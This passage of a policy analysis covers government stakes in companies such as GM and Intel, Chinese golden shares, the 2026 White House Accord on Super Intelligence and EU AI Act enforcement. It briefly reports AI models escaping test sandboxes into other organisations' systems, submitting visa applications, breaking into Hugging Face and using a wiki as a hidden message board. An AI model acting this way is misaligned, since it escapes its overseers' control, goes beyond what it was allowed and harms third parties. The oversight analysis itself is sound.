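| Violations of drinking-water health standards | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for an air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
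| A fine for an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action for a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a given year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant.

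The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations, because only the result for fines is clearly more than chance. Konisky and Teodoro reply that they had records for nearly every facility rather than a sample. But even a complete record can contain differences that arose by chance, so the result for fines deserves more weight than the other two.

The study is a limited guide to a government stake in OpenAI, because most of the regulators had no financial interest in the plants and utilities they treated leniently. Local governments owned 87% of the public power plants and 95% of the public water utilities, while the regulators worked for the federal government or the states. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, is a closer match. It resisted federal environmental laws that obstructed its Tellico Dam, lost in court, and then got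 Congress to exempt the dam.

OpenAI also doesn't need a city council's permission to raise its prices, so the main explanation for the extra violations would not apply to it. The reason for going easy on fines would apply only in proportion to the government's stake. If the federal government imposes a $100 million fine on a company it wholly owns, it moves its own money from one account to another. If it owns 5% of the company, it collects $100 million and its shares lose about $5 million, so the fine would still be worth imposing. But delaying a model would lower the value of the government's shares without bringing in any money to offset the loss, and a review is much more likely to end in a delay than in a fine.

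### General Motors and the ignition switch

In 2009 the US government rescued General Motors (GM) with nearly $50 billion and received about 60% of the company, according to Fortune (2025). The Treasury sold many of its shares when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010 and the last in December 2013, losing about $10 billion overall. The Obama administration promised to stay out of daily management and to vote only on major matters such as the choice of directors. Congress had also helped design protections against conflicts between the government's interests as an investor and its public duties, according to *The Shareholder President*, a law review article.

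During those years, millions of GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position when a driver's knee bumped the key, stopping the engine and possibly keeping the air bags from inflating in a crash. By June 2015, GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths. The timing of the recall looks suspicious because GM announced it in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares.

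The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, was responsible for finding such defects. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle* (2015), by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes how NHTSA missed this one.

| Date | What happened at NHTSA | Government's share of GM |
|---|---|---|
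| November 2007 | Officials declined to investigate air bags that had failed to open | None |
| 2008 | The employee monitoring the problem left, and nobody took over | None |
| February 2010 | Two employees read a new crash investigation and reported nothing | About 60% |
| 2010 | An employee suggested reviving the 2007 proposal, then dropped the idea | About 60% until November |
| 2012–2013 | Staff read only one of 13 relevant reports from GM, mostly because their software couldn't open the files | A third or less, and falling |

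The regulator made its most important mistake in 2007, when it rejected a proposal that had linked the air bag failures to four deaths and 29 crashes. The government owned no shares in GM at the time. Staff didn't understand when the air bags were supposed to open, and three of the people assigned to screen air bag problems had no training in air bags. The same ignorance could easily explain the later mistakes.

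From 2013 until the recall, NHTSA's first screener passed on only 3% of complaints about the affected cars for a closer look, compared with about 10% of complaints in general. The difference might suggest special treatment, but the screener gave low priority to engine problems, and a stall caused by a faulty switch can easily look like one. He also had to sort around 330 complaints a day in about half his working time. NHTSA was lax with other companies too. One manufacturer left about 1,700 claims of death and injury out of its reports, and the agency took no enforcement action until the company admitted it.

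The government owned most of GM, so it might also have wanted to be hard on GM's competitor Toyota. NHTSA investigated Toyota over cars that accelerated unexpectedly. The inspector general reported in 2011 that the agency followed its established procedures with Toyota and other manufacturers. This is mildly reassuring, though the 2015 audit found serious faults in how the agency chose what to investigate.

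NHTSA may still have been quietly reluctant to embarrass a company the government had just rescued. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how NHTSA treated GM and its competitors before, during and after the government's ownership, which requires more than the history of a single defect.

### Intel and the Commerce Department

The Intel stake, which Trump has used as a model for AI companies, has fewer protections than the GM stake had. On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, just under 10% of the company, to the Commerce Department. In return, the government would pay out $8.9 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. The government had already awarded Intel this money as grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking.

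Whether Intel had a real choice is in dispute. According to papers unsealed in a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal, a Commerce Department official told Intel's finance chief not to make "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that a refusal would have consequences he could not predict (Los Angeles Times, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give*, 2026). Intel's lawyers say the company negotiated an agreement that benefited both sides, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*.

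The department's stake in Intel was worth $61.7 billion at its peak on 30 June 2026 and $27.1 billion on 1 December. Both figures include shares that the department will receive only as Intel gets paid for a military chip programme.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said before the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares. In the end the shares did have votes, but the department must use them to support the board's candidates and recommendations. It may vote freely on three kinds of proposal:

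- those that would violate the agreement or the government's warrants, which are rights to buy more shares
- those that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government
- those that would seriously hinder Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal

An official could stretch the second exception a long way, because the government has dealings with Intel on taxes, defence, grants and trade.

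The Commerce Department also runs export controls, through BIS. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, so the bureau's decisions can greatly affect the company. At the December price, a decision that cut Intel's value by a tenth would reduce the value of the department's holding by $2.7 billion. *The Shareholder President* objects that Congress played no part in the deal and that the deal has no safeguards against this kind of conflict.

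There is no public evidence that BIS has relaxed an export rule for Intel, but reporters have found one situation where the conflict could matter. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Intel had tested chipmaking tools from ACM Research, a company with units under US sanctions. Reuters had no evidence that Intel had broken any rule, according to the version in the Taipei Times (2025). The sanctioned units are on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to an organisation but usually not what they may buy from it. A bipartisan group of senators wrote to Intel about the tests in March 2026, according to *Slotkin, Warren, Cotton Press Intel on its Reported Use of Chipmaking Tools* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office. If the government wanted to restrict such purchases, the Commerce Department might have to help write a rule that hurt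 its own investment.

The department loosened its conditions on the grants. When the deal closed on 27 August 2025, it removed the construction milestones Intel had to reach before receiving money, its right to a share of the projects' cash flow above certain levels, and workforce requirements that went beyond the law (Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) for that date). It kept limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries and on joint research with certain foreign organisations. This was clearly gentler treatment, but it was part of the exchange for the shares, not a favour to a company the government already owned. An AI developer could seek a similar trade.

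Officials also tried to find customers for Intel. In August 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was in Washington asking for relief from a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips. Trump and Lutnick reportedly urged him during the talks to have Intel make some of Apple's chips. Apple got its exemption, and almost a year later Trump announced that Apple would use Intel. MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026), which summarises The Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that Nvidia and SpaceX signed deals with Intel after similar pressure.

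The shares may not explain this. The talks with Apple took place in the same month as the share deal, and the government had wanted more chips made in America for years. But the stake gave officials another reason to send business to Intel instead of its competitors, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, and they could use their power over tariffs to back up the request. Trump may also gain personally. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* reports that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House reportedly says his children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

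Intel's managers now treat Lutnick much like a powerful private investor. Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive, visits Commerce Department officials about once a month and reports to Lutnick on customers and operations, according to 鉅亨網's *英特爾翻身有靠山？*, a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting. Before Intel announced a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Lutnick, who approved (Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026)). The terms Intel disclosed in 2025 did not mention a right for Lutnick to veto such a sale.

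### China's special management shares

China's government has used much smaller holdings to gain influence inside private companies. A state body typically buys 1% of a company, known as a special management share or golden share, and receives rights that an ordinary investor with 1% would not get. China's media regulator advised state buyers to ask for a board seat and the right to moderate content, according to PocketGamer.biz's *China takes steps to tighten grip on tech by acquiring 'golden shares'*.

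In April 2021 a state-owned company took a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's owner. The buyer had three state owners, including a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao (Yang and Goh 2021). The stake cost 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price values the whole subsidiary at only about $31 million, so the buyer probably cared more about the rights that came with the stake than about financial returns.

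The buyer could appoint a director with the right to chair a "content safety committee", according to a student brief from GW Law. The government chose Wu Shugang, who had supervised online commentary for the internet regulator. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, says the government's holdings in ByteDance and the social media company Sina also allow it to veto important business decisions (Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*).

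In January 2023, an entity under the regulator's fund also took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023) cites two people who said the aim was to tighten control of content on Alibaba's video service, Youku, and its web browser. The subsidiary's new director had the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. A state-owned media group took 1% of another Alibaba subsidiary and appointed one of its own executives to the board, according to AsiaFundManagers' *China takes golden shares in Alibaba, Tencent next*.

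Outsiders know much less about how the directors have used these rights. When a deal was made, it was often unclear which rights the government was getting, and there is little public evidence of vetoes or of decisions by ByteDance's committee. The directors may rarely need to use a veto, because managers who expect one can change their plans first.

The Chinese government could already punish companies without owning shares in them. It had blocked the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial company, and barred the taxi service DiDi from taking new customers. But a government-appointed director can hear of a new feature during planning and object before anyone builds it, whereas an outside regulator may learn of it only at launch. American officials want early access to AI models for a similar reason, though a director stays after the review ends.

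ByteDance and Alibaba also develop leading AI models, but these 1% holdings are in subsidiaries that run video, news and browsing services. It isn't clear whether the holdings give officials any say over the models. Funds owned by Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Chengdu, invested in the model developer Z.ai in 2025, but those investments looked more like ordinary efforts to attract an industry than attempts to control content. China's internet regulator has more direct power over AI services through its registration rules.

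The United States also has a golden share, in U.S. Steel. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the Trump administration obtained the right to block U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or closing plants before certain dates. The government can also appoint one independent director. "We have a golden share, which I control," Trump said (Los Angeles Times, *The Trump administration's investments in corporate stocks raise fears of 'crony capitalism'*, 2026). A similar share in an AI developer could let a president block a release without a finding that the model was dangerous.

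### Votes and the shareholder's other powers

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings. The Treasury held 60% of GM's shares, enough to control the company, but promised not to do so. A 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary came with a director who could chair the committee on content. The 5% stake that OpenAI discussed giving the government could therefore bring very little control or a great deal, and the public would need to see the shareholder agreement to know which.

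The Intel agreement restricts how the government can vote its shares, but this is less of a safeguard than it appears. Lutnick didn't need votes to influence Tan or Cook, because the administration controls grants, tariffs and export licences. A promise to vote with the board also strengthens managers against the other shareholders. If the government held OpenAI shares on Intel's terms, and other investors proposed a stricter safety policy that the board opposed, the government would normally have to vote against the policy.

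There is modest evidence that governments are lenient with companies they own, and it is clearest for facilities they owned outright. At Intel, the evidence that officials promoted the company is stronger than the evidence that they overlooked violations. It would therefore make sense to watch for favours to AI companies as well as missed dangers. An administration that owned part of OpenAI might review its models strictly but still use unrelated negotiations to press other companies to buy them.

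It also matters which department holds the shares. If the government held a stake in OpenAI as it does in Intel, the Commerce Department would own the shares while one of its offices, CAISI, tested OpenAI's models. Another, BIS, could restrict a competitor's models, as it did with Fable 5. The GM arrangement was better because the Treasury held the shares and the Department of Transportation regulated the cars, though both answered to the same president. The Treasury would be less suitable for AI shares now that Executive Order 14409 has given it a part in the review. An independent trustee would be safer if neither the president nor the reviewing agencies could tell it how to vote or when to sell.

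## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and rules written with the companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is voluntary, like the review under Executive Order 14409. Officials carry out that review shortly before a model's release, while under the Accord the companies promise to oversee their own models from training onwards.

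### The four promises

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
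2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet and logs in to another company's server. The controls should detect this and cut the model off. The internal team then works out how the model escaped and closes the gap, and the auditor later checks whether the controls would catch a second attempt. Both report to the board committee, so an executive in a hurry to launch would find it harder to hide the incident. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed test incidents.

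The June order's threshold concerns only cyber capability, while the Accord's controls also cover biology, chemistry and a model's own misbehaviour. The controls apply before release, so they could cover a company's internal use of a new model, as with Mythos Preview.

The Accord's weakness is that it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word and makes nobody responsible for enforcement. Companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is also no common test and no government-appointed auditor. One company could therefore test whether its model can break out of a sandbox, while another checked only that its staff had filled in the right forms, and both could truthfully say that they had kept the promise.

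Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The second comparison is odd, since courts enforce a constitution. Ignoring the Accord may still carry some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. The FTC might act against a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the Accord uses.

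The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and that they would carry out the steps in any case. On the same day, Trump promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NPR also reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before.

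### Deadlines and a task force

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies to agree on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

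The companies hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the auditors must either wait or help write the standards they will later apply. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has tested anything because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines are still an improvement, since anyone can now ask OpenAI or Meta on 1 January who its auditor is.

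The officials at the meeting belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor was previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*.

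Clayton's office has the same difficulty as the NSA. He oversees the intelligence agencies, which want to use the most capable models, while his task force is supposed to address the risks of those models. The administration has also made preventing "overregulation" one of the task force's purposes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

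The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the Accord's deadlines. At the same meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They also decided to develop a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

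Even so, the task force has sometimes sounded as if cooperation were mandatory. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force told laboratories to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That warning might well remind companies of the export-control order against Fable 5.

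### Auditors the companies choose

A company that hires its own auditor normally chooses and pays it. For example, a developer might receive proposals from two firms, one for ten weeks of work with access to the unreleased model and the other for two weeks with a folder of documents. Either would satisfy the Accord, but the second is cheaper and less likely to find anything embarrassing. Both firms also have a reason to please the developer, because they know it will choose an auditor again next year.

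Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business, but her examples are convincing. An auditor who helped design a company's controls is a poor judge of them, and customers can easily mistake a favourable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, explain their methods, state what they left out, and have someone independent check their work.

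Financial auditing shows that an audit can work even when the client pays for it, since listed American companies pay their own auditors too. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. Clayton knows this system well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises it. The six companies could let independent directors choose their auditors without any new law, since they have all promised to have an independent board committee. Under the Accord, that committee receives the auditor's reports but isn't made responsible for choosing the auditor.

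Two of the signatories have announced more detailed arrangements with outside evaluators, which they may count towards the third promise. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto a report. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

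OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements covering four organisations that test AI models or study how they work: METR again, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

Anthropic's terms with METR look somewhat better for the public, because almost everything about an unreleased model is confidential, so a right to redact confidential information could cover a great deal. A week's delay to repair a flaw before attackers read about it is sensible, but a report that appears two months after the launch is little use to a hospital that has already bought the model. OpenAI can only request a delay, though an assessor that wants to keep its access may find it hard to refuse. But OpenAI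 has four sets of outsiders with different specialities, and one may notice what another misses.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners work for the government, and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. If they found something alarming, they could not order Anthropic to do anything. They could publish it, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are generally secret.

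Having METR in both companies could help outsiders compare them. It also suggests that few organisations can do this work, though all six signatories are supposed to have an auditor by the end of December. A shortage gives good auditors some power to insist on proper access, but it also makes it more likely that some companies will settle for an experienced auditing firm that knows little about AI.

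### What an agreement with the White House leaves out

When Trump signed the June order, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should come "through democratic institutions" and with broad input, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg started thinking about the Accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, a week before the Accord was signed, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and they discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about a set of principles and sent a draft to other executives, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: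 Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

The worry is that the Accord's promises will take the place of law. There is nothing wrong with executives making written promises for their own companies, and Google can hire an auditor without a vote in Congress. But members of Congress may treat the Accord as a reason to wait, or later copy it into a statute along with its omissions. Officials could also begin to punish companies that fall short of it, and it would then work like a rule that no legislature had passed. The companies had already commented on the secret framework under the June order, so this would be the second set of rules they helped the White House write.

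Congressional hearings would have brought in people who work for neither side. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thought that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Both spoke to a reporter after the document was finished. At a hearing beforehand, members of Congress could have raised the same objections with Zuckerberg and asked why his draft let companies keep their audits private.

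The meeting of 3 December is a smaller example. CNA (2026) reports that the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". They may be right, but everyone involved in that statement has an interest in avoiding alarm. At a hearing, an outside cryptographer could have challenged it.

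A recorded vote lets voters hold individual politicians accountable. Johnson helped start the conversation and attended the White House meeting, but neither he nor any other member of Congress had to vote on the Accord. If its controls fail, voters can blame Trump, who cannot run again, but they will have no votes on the Accord by which to judge members of Congress.

The Accord is not a regulation, so it was not subject to the public comment and judicial review that come with ordinary rulemaking. For example, a water utility that thought the four layers too weak had no draft to comment on and has no decision to challenge in court.

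Smaller developers were not among the signatories either. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set "standards and best practices", which could spread to other companies. Suppose hospitals and insurers start to ask every AI supplier for the same kind of audit, at $2 million a year. That would be a negligible expense for Google, but a startup with $10 million would spend a fifth of its money on the audit in the first year. Desai also warns that an assurance process too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market.

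The task force has promised to consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and state law enforcement, among others, which gives the public some voice. But officials can choose whom to invite, and they don't have to publish what they hear or respond to it.

### How far the replies go

Defenders of the Accord can point out that legislatures are slow. Congress enacted none of the licensing proposals of 2023, and opponents blocked an AI bill on the day of the signing. Zuckerberg's draft became an agreement in about a week. If models improve every few months, a modest promise made now may prevent more harm than a better law passed in three years.

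The need for speed is a good reason to skip a vote, at least for a temporary measure, but not to skip hearings and public comment. A committee can hold a hearing in a few weeks without passing anything, as the House did in July on the order against Fable 5. The four months between the signing and the deadline for the companies' internal standards also left plenty of time to publish drafts and take comments for 30 days.

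Another defence is that the companies have the expertise. Few members of Congress could say how to monitor a model during training, and a law that prescribed the wrong method might stop engineers from using a better one. This justifies letting the companies draft the technical parts, such as the controls in the first layer. But legislators do not need special knowledge of AI to decide whether a company should publish its audits, who should choose the auditor or what should happen when it breaks a promise, and the companies have the most to gain from lenient answers to these questions. Outsiders such as METR and the British AISI also have enough expertise to advise a legislature.

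The most persuasive defence is that companies can try out voluntary steps before they become compulsory. Nobody yet knows how best to audit a frontier model. If a method proves useless, a company can replace it within weeks, while a statute might keep it in place for years. Shri Narayanan, another professor at the University of Southern California, thought that the Accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

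However, an experiment is useful only if people can see the results. If all six auditors reported privately by next summer that the controls work, Congress would not know whether the models were safe or the auditors had asked easy questions. The METR and OpenAI agreements are a much better trial than the Accord requires, because the evaluators publish. But even that trial would involve only companies willing to sign, and a law has to work on unwilling companies too. So this defence supports waiting about a year before writing detailed audit rules into law, provided that the companies publish the scope and main findings of their audits in the meantime.

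Companies can also capture a statute, as Stigler's example of airline licensing suggests. A captured law could be worse for a startup than the Accord, which doesn't bind the startup and which a later president could ignore. It is probably too optimistic to assume that Congress would have produced a fairer text than Zuckerberg's.

But this defence is about the quality of the rules and does little for accountability. When an industry gets its way in Congress, its opponents can usually find the amendment, see who voted for it and campaign to repeal it. Outsiders know about the drafting of the Accord mostly through unnamed sources who spoke to reporters.

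None of these arguments addresses the lack of judicial review. This matters little while the Accord remains a set of promises, since a company that dislikes them can decline to sign, as Microsoft and Amazon did. Judicial review would become important if the task force decided a company had failed to "take responsibility" and another part of the government then cancelled its contracts or restricted its exports. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's label in court because the Pentagon had to rely on particular statutes. A company punished informally for falling short of the Accord would first have to prove that it was punished for that reason.

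## Review by statute in the European Union and China

The White House Accord and the review under Executive Order 14409 both depend on companies' consent. The European Union and China instead regulate AI models through published legal rules and penalize companies that break them. In the EU, a frontier developer has legal duties but can release a model without approval. In China, a company must file a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, and the filing works much like a licence.

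### A frontier developer's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models. Their developers must document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have further duties. A model is placed in this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 29 days.

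The first of these duties begins during development. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. In the same notice, the developer can argue that the model is less dangerous than the amount of computing suggests. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before its launch, whereas American officials reportedly want to see one as close to release as possible.

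Before release, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation among these risks, so the Act covers a much wider range of risks than the American cyber threshold. The developer must also protect the model from theft, keep records of its tests, which the Commission can demand, and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

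The Act doesn't require prior approval for any of this. A developer can launch in all 27 member states the day after it finishes its tests, even if nobody at the Commission has read the documents. In October the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

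The Commission must initiate any intervention itself. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it can demand information, test a model or have someone else test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model in the EU, or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

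Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €600 million for a company with annual sales of €20 billion. For a startup with annual sales of €50 million, it is €15 million, or 30% of sales. The Commission can also fine a company for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model.

The Act also covers open-weight models. Developers of smaller open models can skip some of the paperwork, but the news site Arab 48 notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. This is a better rule than leaving open models out, as the American framework reportedly does. But nobody can recall published weights, so safety depends almost entirely on the developer's own tests before release.

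### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks but gives little detail on how. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models.

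A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework stating in advance which risks it will accept and how it will measure them. It then writes a report on each new model and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, around the time of launch. The chapter also specifies how long counts as "undue delay". For example, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model.

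Signing is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The Commission promised signatories a lighter burden and more legal certainty in an announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

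The companies had a say in the Code, as they did in the White House Accord, and large developers could afford to send more people to the consultations than consumer groups could. Capture is less of a worry with the Code than with the Accord for two reasons. The experts wrote the Code, while Mark Zuckerberg drafted the Accord himself. The Code also explains how to comply with the Act, which elected politicians had already passed, so a weak chapter would not cancel the Act's duties.

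### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, and the office still prefers these to formal orders. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

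In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information, and the Commission said on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them (The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026)). Some questions concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others concerned copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the companies.

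OpenAI also filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Commission confirmed receiving the report on 7 September but would not say when it had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report promptly. The Commission often says little about how it applies the EU's public rules.

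On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It may struggle to staff them. Before August, Virkkunen had said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

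The first big case is likely to concern tests that went wrong. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests each about the summer's break-ins and received their replies on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but the Commission confirms only that it is assessing the replies. It had not fined any frontier developer under these rules by early December.

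The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins at all. But Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks of developing them as well as selling them. That duty would mean very little if it began only at launch, so the Commission seems to have the better argument. The outcome would matter beyond this case, because if the exemption covers everything before release, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months with hardly any supervision.

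Politics could also slow the Commission down. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and both targets are American.

The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did little to help frontier developers, because they left the duties for the most advanced models in place. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the package of changes in force since 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The package gave the AI Office more power by making it solely responsible for AI products, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying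 model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

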